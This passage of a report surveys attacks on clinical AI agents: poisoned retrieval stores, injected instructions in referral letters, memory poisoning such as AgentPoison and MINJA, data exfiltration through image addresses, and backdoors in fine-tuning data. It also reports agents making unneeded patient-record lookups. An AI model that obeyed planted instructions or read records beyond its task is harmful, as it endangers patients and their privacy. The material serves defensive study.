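Altering only the images may not lower a model's performance. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the medical model LLaVA-Med had an F1 score of 58.0 on questions about chest X-rays before the attack, 53.7 with false texts, 59.1 with false images, and 47.1 with the strongest combination of both. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The exact figures need caution because the abstract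 gives the model's lowest score as 51.36, while the results give 47.1.

#### Knowledge graphs

Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, such as a link recording that warfarin interacts with a particular antibiotic. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) treats corrupting these graphs as an attack on agents' reasoning. An attacker who can edit a medical graph wouldn't need to write a persuasive passage, or any false statement that a doctor could notice. Deleting one link might be enough, because an agent that looks up the interaction and finds nothing may conclude that there isn't one.

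### What a model does with a bad document

Amirshahi's team measured a simple form of P(harm given retrieved) by giving models one document and checking whether their answers agreed with medical evidence. The questions were about whether a treatment works, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already classed the documents as helpful or harmful. Another language model identified each answer's position on whether the treatment works.

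The table shows the share of correct answers to 27 questions about general medical treatments, when the question itself was neutral.

| Model | No document | One helpful document | One harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

The harmful documents were web pages that people had written, not attacks designed for language models. GPT-4.1 did worst with documents that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

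GPT-4.1's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Without any document, it was right 92.5% of the time when the question assumed the correct answer and 66.7% of the time when it assumed the wrong one. With only 27 questions, each percentage could be off by ten points or more, but the drop caused by harmful documents is too large to be due to chance.

When the retrieved material also included helpful documents, the models could remain accurate. This fits the MedMisBench result that a false sentence did much less damage if the model also saw the true one.

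### MPIB and the severity of harm

A wrong answer about a stroke is more dangerous than one about zinc. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*) to measure how severe the harm from an attack could be. Its 9,697 cases come from MedQA, which contains the exam questions that Sakib and colleagues used, and from PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts.

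| Type of case | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 2,734 | Measure normal performance and unnecessary refusals |
| Borderline questions | 5,737 | Test questions with unclear or missing details |
| Direct attacks | 644 | Put an instruction in the user's question |
| Retrieved attacks | 582 | Put a poisoned document in the context |

Only about one case in eight is an attack. The poisoned documents exaggerate evidence, leave out warnings, contain made-up citations or altered doses, or are disguised as urgent hospital policy. Many contain no command to the model, so they are closer to false clinical statements than to prompt injection as defined earlier.

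A language model scores each answer from 0 to 4 on a scale based partly on existing systems for grading side effects and medication errors.

| Score | Meaning | Counts towards ASR | Counts towards CHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe and correct | No | No |
| 1 | Minor inaccuracy with no clinical effect | No | No |
| 2 | Moderate error that could mislead | Yes | No |
| 3 | Serious error that could cause harm | Yes | Yes |
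| 4 | Critical or catastrophic error | Yes | Yes |

The clinical harm event rate (CHER) is the share of attacked cases with a score of 3 or 4:

CHER = (attacked cases scored 3 or 4) ÷ (all attacked cases)

The attack success rate (ASR) uses the same cases but also counts those with a score of 2. The difference between the two rates is the share of attacks that produced a misleading answer without severe potential harm.

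#### Results for 13 models

Lee, Jang and Choi evaluated 13 models on 67 direct and 64 retrieved attacks set aside for testing. The table shows results for five of the models with no added defence.

| Model | Direct: ASR | Direct: CHER | Retrieved: ASR | Retrieved: CHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
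| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

For Qwen-2.5-72B, 34 of the 64 retrieved attacks succeeded, but only 5 of the answers were severe enough to count towards CHER. Llama-3.1-70B had a similar ASR but 24 severe answers. A hospital that compared the two models by ASR alone would see almost no difference. Meditron-70B had the highest rates in the table, despite being trained on medical text.

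One of the benchmark's examples helps explain the gap between the rates. The question is whether clinicians should use home visits and phone calls to help tuberculosis patients in China keep taking their medicine. A forged editor's note calls these methods unreliable and recommends that staff watch patients take each dose. A model that repeated the note would misrepresent the study, but the patient would still get a recognised form of care.

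MPIB uses different questions for direct attacks and poisoned documents, so its results don't establish that direct attacks are far more dangerous. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 concern emergencies and the rest concern medication. Of the 582 retrieved attacks, 548 concern guidelines and research evidence, and the rest are general questions. A wrong answer about an emergency is more likely to receive a 3 or 4, wherever the attacker put the false text. MPIB doesn't test how a poisoned document would affect an answer about an emergency.

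#### How far to trust the numbers

Every retrieval-based attack in MPIB includes a poisoned document that is assumed to have been retrieved already, so the benchmark measures the probability of harm given retrieval. In a small separate check, each forged document competed with nine others, and three kinds of retrieval software consistently ranked it in the top three, though a store with thousands of documents would be a harder test.

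The number of test cases is small. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the researchers estimate a 95% confidence interval for CHER of 1.6% to 15.6%.

The judge is a bigger problem, because only 72.8% of its judgments were in a valid format and the main results count every invalid one as unsafe. This rule doesn't change the 7.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B, but it greatly raises the rates for some other models. MedGemma-27B's CHER for retrieved attacks falls from 26.6% to 3.1% when invalid judgments no longer count as harm, so 15 of its 17 severe cases were formatting failures by the judge. For direct attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, the same change lowers CHER from 86.6% to 34.3%.

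The harm ratings also depend on which model judges the answers. The main judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, which also helped to build the benchmark and was one of the models under test. It rated 59.7% of its own validly judged answers to direct attacks as severely harmful, while two other judges rated none of them that way. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether an answer was severe, so people can apply the scale fairly consistently, but their agreement doesn't show the automated judge was right. Lee, Jang and Choi warn against treating the rates as absolute.

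The 13 models are also old, mostly from 2023 and 2024. In July 2026, the researchers added a limited test of newer ones. For retrieved attacks, GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 40.6% and a CHER of 0%. The 0% is encouraging, but a model with a true CHER of 4% would still have about a 7% chance of producing no severe answer in 64 cases. For direct attacks, GPT-5.5's CHER was 62.7%, close to that of Qwen-2.5-72B. The test also recorded refusals in 81.2% of the retrieved attacks on GPT-5.5, so at least 14 of the 64 answers must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. This overlap is another reason to doubt the automated scores.

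### Who could alter the documents

All of these experiments start after the attacker has put something in the store. How hard that would be depends on the kind of store.

The most likely attackers of a hospital's own guidelines are employees and vendors with permission to edit documents, or someone who steals their passwords. Zuo and colleagues consider a more open system that regularly takes in new material from users or automated feeds. An attacker could submit a false document to such a system through the normal process, without direct access to the store. A hospital that copies every file from a shared folder into its guideline store has a system like this, even if nobody planned it.

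It is much easier to place false papers on preprint servers, which publish research before other scientists have reviewed it. In early 2024, a team led by the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they published two blog posts about it and two research reports on a preprint server. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated the false information.

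The experiment shows that an outsider with little more than a website account can get false medical text into widely used AI systems. It is weaker evidence about retrieval, because the chatbots could have learned about bixonimania either in training or through a web search. No genuine paper described the disease, so the false documents had no competition, whereas a forged preprint about warfarin would have to outrank decades of research.

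Agents that search the open web are exposed in the same way. Zou's team cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages. Anyone can also publish a website.

A licensed reference, such as a commercial database of drug interactions, is probably the hardest source to alter. Outsiders can't normally edit it, so an attacker would need to deceive or bribe an editor, break into the publisher's systems, or change the copy a hospital receives. An attack on the publisher could reach every hospital that subscribes, and doctors would have good reason to trust the altered information. Changing one hospital's copy would be easier but would affect only that hospital.

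### How this differs from attacks on imaging

An ordinary image classifier processes one patient's image and retrieves no documents. The trained model is the only component shared across patients, so an attacker who wants to affect many of them with one alteration has to corrupt the training data or put something in front of the camera. The table compares a backdoor with two forms of retrieval poisoning.

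| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access and skill | Success | Patients reached by one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a classifier | Training images and their labels | Access to the training data | Chosen label when the trigger is present | Everyone whose image carries the trigger |
| Poisoned guideline passage | One page in the store | Ability to add or edit documents, some medical knowledge | Agent gives the false advice | Everyone whose question retrieves it |
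| Poisoned image and report | One stored image and its text | Ability to add pairs, a sample of the store, programming | Wrong answer about a different patient's image | Everyone whose image is similar enough |

Retrieval poisoning is easier to carry out than a training-data backdoor, and easier to undo if somebody notices it. A poisoned page can take effect as soon as the software adds it to the store, and the hospital can remove it by deleting the page. A backdoor takes effect only after the developer trains the model on the corrupted data, and removing it means changing the model again.

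The attack by Yang's team uses the mathematics of adversarial examples to manipulate search results rather than to fool a classifier into giving the wrong diagnosis. A faint change to a stored image moves it up the results, and the text attached to that image supplies the false diagnosis. A radiologist who carefully examined the new patient's X-ray would find no sign of tampering, because the attacker never altered it.

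### Checking where a document came from

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who changed it and when. A publisher can digitally sign a document so that the hospital's software can reject any altered copy.

Retrieval makes checking signatures slightly harder because the software splits documents into passages and stores them separately. If it checks the signature only when a document arrives, someone with access to the store could alter a passage afterwards. The software would need to link each passage to its signed original and check the passage again before giving it to the model. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents, lists cryptographic provenance tracking among the open challenges in securing agents' connections to tools and data.

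A valid signature proves who published a document, not that it is true. The bixonimania papers came from a preprint server, and that server's signature on them would have been genuine. A hospital therefore also needs to decide which sources to trust for which questions. It might let the agent use only a licensed database for drug interactions, but allow research papers for questions about rare diseases. This filter would lower P(retrieved) for a forged preprint to zero on warfarin questions. It would also hide a real preprint that reported a new interaction, so the hospital would depend on its database to add new findings quickly.

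Filters for suspicious content have done less well. Yang's team tried removing images and texts that were unusually similar to each other or unusually different from the rest, as well as pairs whose image and text did not match. None of these filters much changed how often the software retrieved the poisoned pairs. Zou's team found that rewording questions and checking for text to which a language model assigns low probability were not enough to stop PoisonedRAG. A well-written false guideline may have none of the signs of manipulation that these filters are designed to detect.

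The defences in MPIB gave mixed results. Telling the model to prioritise the system prompt over retrieved text lowered CHER for Qwen-2.5-72B from 7.8% to 1.6%, a change of four cases, but raised ASR for Llama-3.1-8B from 57.8% to 75.0%. Using a small model to remove instructions from retrieved documents raised CHER for another medical model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, from 64.1% to 75.0%. Removing instructions wouldn't always help, since many of the poisoned documents contain false claims rather than commands.

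The results from Amirshahi's team also suggest giving the model passages from several sources. The software could limit how many passages come from the same publisher, or require two independent sources before the agent recommends a change in treatment. This would make it harder for forged passages to outnumber genuine ones. Articles that cite the same false preprint should not count as independent sources.

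Hospitals should also log the passages retrieved for each answer. If someone discovers in June that a guideline page has been false since January, deleting it protects only future patients. With the log, the hospital could identify the doctors who received advice based on the page, contact them and check their patients. It could also find out whether an agent had saved any of that advice in its long-term memory, where it would remain after the page was deleted.

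## Attacks through memory, tools and other agents

When an agent can only give advice, a person has to act on it before it can harm a patient. An agent with tools and memory can do more damage. In the warfarin case, a false sentence could lead the agent to order a dangerous antibiotic, disclose another patient's record, or save a false memory that changes its answer about the next patient. Most of this can't happen with an image classifier, which only returns a label.

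### From a referral letter to an order

Suppose the outside clinic's employee adds an instruction to the letter, telling any AI system that reads it to order the antibiotic and leave out the early blood test. The hospital doctor then asks the agent whether the patient can take the antibiotic.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* divides an attack like this into preconditions, execution and impact. The table does the same for the letter example.

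| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The employee adds the instruction to the letter | A colleague who checks letters before the clinic sends them |
| Precondition | The hospital's software files the letter in the patient's record | A filter that detects commands |
| Precondition | The agent fetches the letter into the model's context | A separate model that reads letters, has no tools and only fills in a form |
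| Execution | The model writes a request to order the antibiotic | Training to ignore commands in documents |
| Execution | The hospital's software receives the request | A rule that blocks this antibiotic for warfarin patients unless the order includes a blood test |
| Execution | The doctor sees the order on screen and approves it | The doctor's own knowledge of the interaction |
| Impact | The pharmacy dispenses the antibiotic | A pharmacist who notices the interaction |

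The attack has to get past every safeguard the hospital uses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter misses 20% of such letters, the model follows 40% of those, the software's rule misses half of the resulting orders, and the doctor approves half of the orders the rule misses. The chance that a letter leads to an approved order is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2%.

That calculation assumes that a letter which gets past one safeguard is no more likely than others to get past the next. But a letter that reads like a normal request from a colleague might get past the filter, the model and the doctor for the same reason, so the real risk could be much higher than 2%.

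### Testing agents that have tools

Researchers could test this attack in existing simulated record systems. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), for example, agents can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. But it measures how well agents do clinical work, and nobody appears to have published a test that plants instructions in such a system to see whether an agent places a dangerous order.

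The closest experiment is in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026), which used synthetic patient records to test an application that writes reports on hospital visits, some of them for Covid-19. In the original design, a single agent had every tool, and the software built its prompts from data held on the user's computer. Kearns compared this with a redesign that splits the work among four agents, gives each a list of permitted tools, builds the prompts on the server, and screens incoming requests for signs of injection.

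The attacker could write in a visit's free-text fields, add notes to stored X-rays that the agent retrieves, or edit a request on its way to the server. Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each route and ran each one once on each of five small, inexpensive models. Editing the request succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. The redesign removed that route by no longer using the user's copy of the data. The table shows how many attacks succeeded by the other two routes.

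| Attacker's goal | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis through a text field | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis through an X-ray note | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The redesign worked well against attacks that needed access the agent didn't have. In six of the seven tool attacks it stopped, the model still tried to make the forbidden call, but the permission list blocked it. The models were apparently just as easy to fool, but the redesign limited the damage they could do.

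An attacker can get a false diagnosis into the report without making the agent use a forbidden tool, because writing a diagnosis there is the agent's job. Two of the attacks imitated a physician's note giving a particular probability of Covid-19, and they succeeded on all five models under both designs. These are probably the most dangerous attacks in the experiment, because the altered report looks like any other.

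The redesign also made ordinary reports more accurate, raising the share without errors from 72.5% to 86.5%, although each report took longer to produce. Kearns tested all the changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. He also wrote the attacks and scored the results himself, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. With only 25 attempts, a count of zero is weak evidence of complete protection. Since the agent wrote reports but could not prescribe, the experiment doesn't show how often an injection would lead to a harmful order.

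### Reading records without a reason

An agent can misuse a tool without changing anything in the record. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents look up patients' identifying details when answering clinical questions that don't require those details. The researchers put unique marker strings among the identifying details in 100 synthetic records, then checked whether the agent fetched those details and whether the markers appeared in its answer. They ran 374,000 trials on five models, varying the strictness of the privacy instructions and the wording of the user's request.

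Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary lookup. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under the weakest instructions but never under the two strictest sets. The other three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, made unnecessary lookups in 14% to 97% of trials under the weakest instructions and in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest.

Under the strictest instructions, 48% to 93% of those three models' unnecessary lookups left no marker in the answer, so someone who reviewed only the answers would miss many of them. US privacy rules generally limit the use of patient data to what a task requires, but they exempt treatment, so these lookups would not necessarily be illegal. They still matter for security because they add to the records an agent could leak.

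The three models fetched identities most often when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had already approved the lookup. Under all but the weakest instructions, this claim led to a lookup in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. An attacker could put the same claim in a referral letter, but Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested only claims in the user's message.

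The original application in Kearns's experiment reused one conversation for every request, so an injection by one user could trigger an unnecessary lookup and leak another patient's report. Seven attacks through text fields and X-ray notes disclosed patient records in that design, but none did in the redesign, where each agent started afresh and saw only the data for its own task.

### Memories that affect the next patient

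Most injections stop working when the conversation ends, but if the agent saves a record of it, the attack can affect people who never saw the malicious text. The two best-known experiments on the memory of clinical agents both attacked EHRAgent, a research agent that answers questions about health records by writing code to search a database. EHRAgent saves past questions with their solutions and retrieves similar ones as examples when it gets a new question.

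#### AgentPoison: a trigger in the question

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker who could add entries to the agent's memory. They put two poisoned entries into a memory of about 700. Both contained a two-token trigger and an example of the agent deleting a patient's data. The attack worked only if a later question contained the trigger.

To find a trigger, a program searched for text that gave a low value of:

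L(t) = −D(t) + λ · R(t)

Here t is the trigger, and D(t) is the average distance between the embeddings of questions that contain it and the embeddings of groups of ordinary questions. R(t) measures how widely the embeddings of questions with the trigger are spread, and λ is the weight given to that spread. A low value means that these embeddings are close together and far from those of ordinary questions, so only questions with the trigger retrieve the poisoned entries. The program also checked that the trigger led to the attacker's chosen action and fitted reasonably well into a sentence.

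Questions with the trigger made EHRAgent produce a delete command in 54% to 69% of tests, depending on the model and the retrieval software. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell, and in some configurations it rose. Rewording each question before the agent read it reduced the attack's success rate to 17%.

The results with Llama 3 are hard to interpret. In one configuration, a rival attack filled the retrieved examples with poisoned entries only 31% of the time but produced delete commands as often as AgentPoison, which did so every time. Some of the commands may therefore have had another cause, and the main results include no rate for an unattacked agent. The abstract also puts the poisoned share of the memory below 0.1%, but two entries in 700 is about 0.3%.

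A more practical problem for the attacker is getting the trigger into a question. Doctors are unlikely to type its two unrelated words by chance, so the attacker would need to alter their questions or have an account. An attacker who can both write to the agent's memory and alter doctors' questions already has a great deal of access to the hospital's systems.

#### MINJA: ordinary questions from an ordinary account

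*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires much less access. The attacker can only ask the agent questions, like any other user, but all users must share one memory for the attack to work.

Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and falsely adds that A's records are now stored under B's number. The agent looks up B and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the false claim, and the agent fills in what is missing from its saved examples. Eventually the agent makes the switch without the claim, and saves an ordinary question about A with a solution that uses B's data. When a doctor later asks for A's latest INR, the agent may retrieve that example and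 report B's result.

The researchers ran this attack on EHRAgent with GPT-4 and two databases of real intensive-care records, swapping patients in MIMIC-III and medicines in eICU. For each of nine pairs per database, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones, then tested the agent on 30 new questions about the targeted patient or medicine.

| Database | What the attack swaps | Attack questions that produced the false reasoning | New questions affected | Average change in accuracy on other questions |
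|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
| eICU | Medicines | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 points |

A hospital that monitored the agent's overall accuracy would probably not notice the poisoning. However, EHRAgent saved every interaction because it had no user to judge whether an answer was right. A system that saved only answers a doctor had confirmed might be harder to poison.

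#### How much a fuller memory helps

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. For three patient pairs, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but for three medicine pairs it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports a sharper fall for the patient swap. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. When the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 6%. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories for each question instead of three.

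The paper concludes that the attack would be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of entries. This is plausible for patients whom doctors often ask about, but the system may hold no correct entries about a newly admitted patient to compete with the false ones. The test also used only one pair of patients, and its retrieval software compared the spelling of questions, whereas Dong and colleagues compared their meaning. Six entries is still a very small memory. *MemPoison* (2026) stored 2,000 ordinary entries before attacking a medical agent and two others.

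Newer models also save false memories. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which did not test clinical agents, attackers planted the memory they wanted in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the attack to work, the agent must also retrieve and use the memory. In separate tests of tasks that required an action, agents retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time when the task was related to the attacker's goal, and 13% to 18% of the time when it wasn't. Attackers can therefore probably target one drug or patient more easily than they can corrupt all of an agent's work.

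#### Keeping false memories out

Hospitals could give each user a separate memory, so that one account can't affect another. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over someone else's account. But the attacker would need a different stolen login for each doctor they wanted to mislead.

A model can also screen questions before they reach the agent. When Dong and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to look for claims that one patient's data was stored under another's, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. The specific instruction is more useful, but it works only if the hospital knows what kind of attack to expect.

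*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes a defence that gives each potential memory a trust score, based partly on a model's assessment of the agent's answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 potential memories, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 malicious ones. All 82 had the highest possible score, so raising the acceptance threshold would not have separated the malicious entries from the rest.

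The table compares these attacks with a backdoor in an image classifier.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access and skill | Success | Patients reached by one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a classifier | Training images and their labels | Access to the training data | Chosen label when the trigger is present | Everyone whose image carries the trigger |
| AgentPoison | Two saved memories and a later question | Ability to write to memory and alter questions, programming | Agent produces a delete command | Everyone whose doctor's question contains the trigger |
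| MINJA | Saved memories, by asking questions | A user account, no programming | Agent uses the wrong patient's data or the wrong medicine | One patient, or everyone whose doctor asks about the medicine |
| Instruction in a letter | One letter | Ability to write the letter, some medical knowledge | Agent orders a dangerous treatment | One |

AgentPoison is the closest to an imaging backdoor, since both need a trigger, but it doesn't require any training.

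### Agents that read each other's work

A false statement can also spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, one agent may draft a note with the wrong INR, a doctor may sign it, and another agent may use it to write the discharge letter. Adding agents doesn't necessarily provide an independent check, because Sakib and colleagues found that several agents that read the same forged passage can all be misled by it.

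Passing information through another agent may make attacks less successful if the format is strict. In Kearns's redesign, a separate agent read the X-ray notes and passed on a structured summary, while the visit's text fields went straight to the agent that wrote the report. This may explain why the redesign more than halved the success of diagnosis attacks through X-ray notes but hardly affected those through text fields. Kearns did not record how each agent handled the text, so he presents this explanation only as a hypothesis.

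### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access that its task requires. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents that work with patient records, limits its main record tools to one patient at a time. A hospital could go further and let the agent open only the record of the patient on the doctor's screen. MINJA's patient swap would then fail, because the software would block a request for patient B's data while the agent was answering a question about patient A. The medicine swap would still work, since it doesn't involve another patient's record.

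Hospitals can also separate permission to read health records from permission to write to them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) lists nine tools that read records and three that write to them. An agent that answers the warfarin question needs to read the medication list and the latest INR, but it doesn't need permission to place orders. The hospital could give that permission to a separate component that acts only after the doctor has chosen a treatment.

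An agent without permission to change a patient's record can still leak data from it. An attacker could tell the agent to include an image in its report, with patient data hidden in the image's web address. When someone opened the report, their computer would request the image and send the data to the attacker's server. Three of the five models in Kearns's original design put such an address in the report when he edited the request, but none did when the instruction was in an X-ray note. An agent with long-term memory can also write to that memory, even if it can't change the record.

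Software can also check each action before it happens. Lee, Banerjee and Lee took lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest instructions and had a model check whether the task required the patient's identity. The share of trials with an unnecessary lookup that left no trace in the answer fell from 3.72% to about 0.02% when DeepSeek checked its own requests, and to zero when Claude Opus 4.8 checked them. DeepSeek wrongly blocked 1.3% of necessary lookups, and Claude wrongly blocked 0.6%. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave the checking models the same criterion they had used to decide which lookups were necessary.

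For orders, fixed rules can catch some errors that a model misses. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of agents' work on a simulated record system. They included wrong patients, doses ten times too high or too low, and orders placed without a required blood test. A program that compared each action with the full record detected 97% of the errors when combined with several language models acting as reviewers. The detection rate would probably be lower in real use, because Ghafouri had used the same program to decide which runs were correct, and many of the planted errors were of types it was built to find.

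Rules also depend on the data they check, so a forged INR could get a dangerous warfarin dose approved.

### Does a doctor's approval make the risk acceptable?

Many developers rely on a clinician to approve whatever the agent proposes. The argument is that a wrong draft does no harm until a qualified person accepts it, just as a senior doctor checks a junior's orders before signing them. It depends on four premises:

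1. The doctor sees what the agent has done and is about to do.
2. The doctor has time to check it.
3. The doctor knows enough to recognise the error.
4. The draft does not sway the doctor's judgment.

None of the attacks on EHRAgent or on Kearns's application had to get past a doctor, so the evidence on these premises is indirect.

An approval screen normally shows the proposed order. It may not show which records the agent opened, what it saved to memory, or which blood test it forgot to look up. Ghafouri's experiment shows how much this can matter. She measured how well language models distinguished faulty runs from correct ones:

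Δ = P(flags the faulty run) − P(flags the correct run)

A reviewer who flags everything gets a Δ of 0, and a perfect reviewer gets 1. If the faulty run and the correct one look identical on screen, no reviewer, human or model, can do better than 0 on average. The table shows the results when Ghafouri told the models to check each step.

| What the reviewing models saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
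|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

These reviewers were models, and the errors were not attacks, so the numbers don't apply directly to doctors. But doctors face a similar problem when they see only the agent's conclusion. In the experiment by Hauke and colleagues, two doctors read a model's answers without the original letters and flagged almost none of the answers that left out diseases.

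Doctors need time to read all the evidence they are shown, which casts doubt on the second premise. Suppose an agent proposes 40 orders a day. Spending two minutes checking each order against the record would take 80 minutes, while a ten-second glance at each would take less than seven. If the hospital bought the agent to save time, it may not have allowed for the longer check. Attacks would also be rare. If one order in 2,000 were malicious, this doctor would see one about every 50 working days, after approving about 2,000 harmless ones.

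Whether a doctor notices an agent's error depends on the kind of error. Most doctors would probably question an order for an interacting antibiotic without a blood test, but their medical knowledge is unlikely to help them notice that the agent has reported another patient's INR. The panel that reviewed MedMisBench found that even false medical claims can be hard to recognise.

The fourth premise conflicts with automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have observed this bias in pilots and in doctors who use decision-support software. An agent's draft may be especially persuasive because it can include a fluent explanation for the wrong choice. Something similar may have happened to Ghafouri's reviewing models, which were worse at noticing errors in the final answer when they could also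 read the agent's reasoning.

Many of the UK GPs surveyed about scribes reported frequent errors, so they evidently read at least some drafts critically. But a survey like this misses any errors the doctors didn't notice.

A doctor's approval is therefore useful against a visible order that breaks a well-known rule, such as the antibiotic without a blood test, but it gives little protection against an unnecessary lookup, a false memory or a result from the wrong patient. A hospital that gives an agent broad access because a doctor approves its orders relies on that doctor to notice things that may never appear on the screen.

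Hospitals can make approval more effective by changing what the doctor sees. Kearns suggests, but has not tested, a design in which ordinary software copies important values directly into the report after the model has finished writing, and flags any disagreement with the model's text. In the warfarin case, the approval screen would show the INR from the laboratory's own system beside the agent's recommendation. An instruction in the letter could not change that INR, although the doctor would still have to read the value.

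## Poisoned fine-tuning data

Data poisoning changes the language model itself, so the hospital cannot stop the attack by deleting bad text from the context, as it can when an attacker alters a letter, a guideline page or a saved memory. If enough of the old letters in the warfarin agent's training data call the antibiotic safe, the agent may recommend it even when the referral letter, the guideline store and the memory are all accurate. A doctor or filter that checks the context will then find nothing false.

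An attacker can corrupt the data used for fine-tuning or for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a developer trains the base model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. A hospital usually can't inspect the pretraining data of a model it downloads, but it could in principle read its own fine-tuning data.

An attacker can create a backdoor at either stage. Poisoned data can also change a model's answers to everyone, without a trigger. Someone who has the model file can alter the parameters directly, which is called weight editing. Goh and colleagues classify this as model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning.

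### What a model learns from a false answer

Each fine-tuning example consists of an input x, such as a patient's record with a question, and a target answer y. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

N is the number of examples, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the target answer in example i. The loss falls as the target answers become more probable, whether or not they are true.

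Suppose 1,000 examples ask whether a patient on warfarin can take the antibiotic. In 900 the target answer is no, in 100 it is yes, and nothing in the records separates the two groups. If q is the probability that the model answers yes, the loss is:

−0.9 · ln(1 − q) − 0.1 · ln q

This is lowest when q = 0.1, so the best-fitting model outputs "yes" 10% of the time, which equals the poisoned share. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the agent will output "no" until the poisoned share passes 50%.

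If all 100 false answers belong to records that mention one particular clinic, and no other record mentions it, the model can fit every example by answering yes when the clinic's name is present and no when it isn't. The name then acts as a trigger. Adding another 10,000 clean examples without the name would do little to weaken this trigger, because none of them pairs the name with a correct answer. The attacker still needs enough examples for the model to learn the connection.

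Real models start with some medical knowledge and never fit their training data this neatly. But the example shows why an attack that works on every patient can need a large share of the data, while a backdoor may need only a certain number of examples.

### How false answers could reach a hospital's training data

The loss formula also shows why some routes are better for an attacker than others. A referral letter from the outside clinic would normally be part of the input x. To change what the agent learns to write, the clinic's employee has to get the false claim into the target answer y, which the hospital's own doctors usually write.

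Doctors could unknowingly repeat an attacker's text in the fine-tuning data by copying it. A doctor in a hurry might paste a paragraph from a letter containing that text into a discharge summary, and the next doctor might copy it from there. If the hospital later selects those summaries as examples of good writing, a sentence the attacker wrote once will appear in several target answers.

Clinicians' corrections are a more direct route for poisoning. Some systems could save each draft with the doctor's edited version and use the edited version as a target answer. A doctor who consistently replaced one drug with another would then be adding that preference to the training data. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe a similar attack in which an insider gives dishonest feedback on a model's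 answers until it favours certain medicines. They expect this to take 6 to 12 months to discover, because it would look like ordinary variation in how doctors prescribe.

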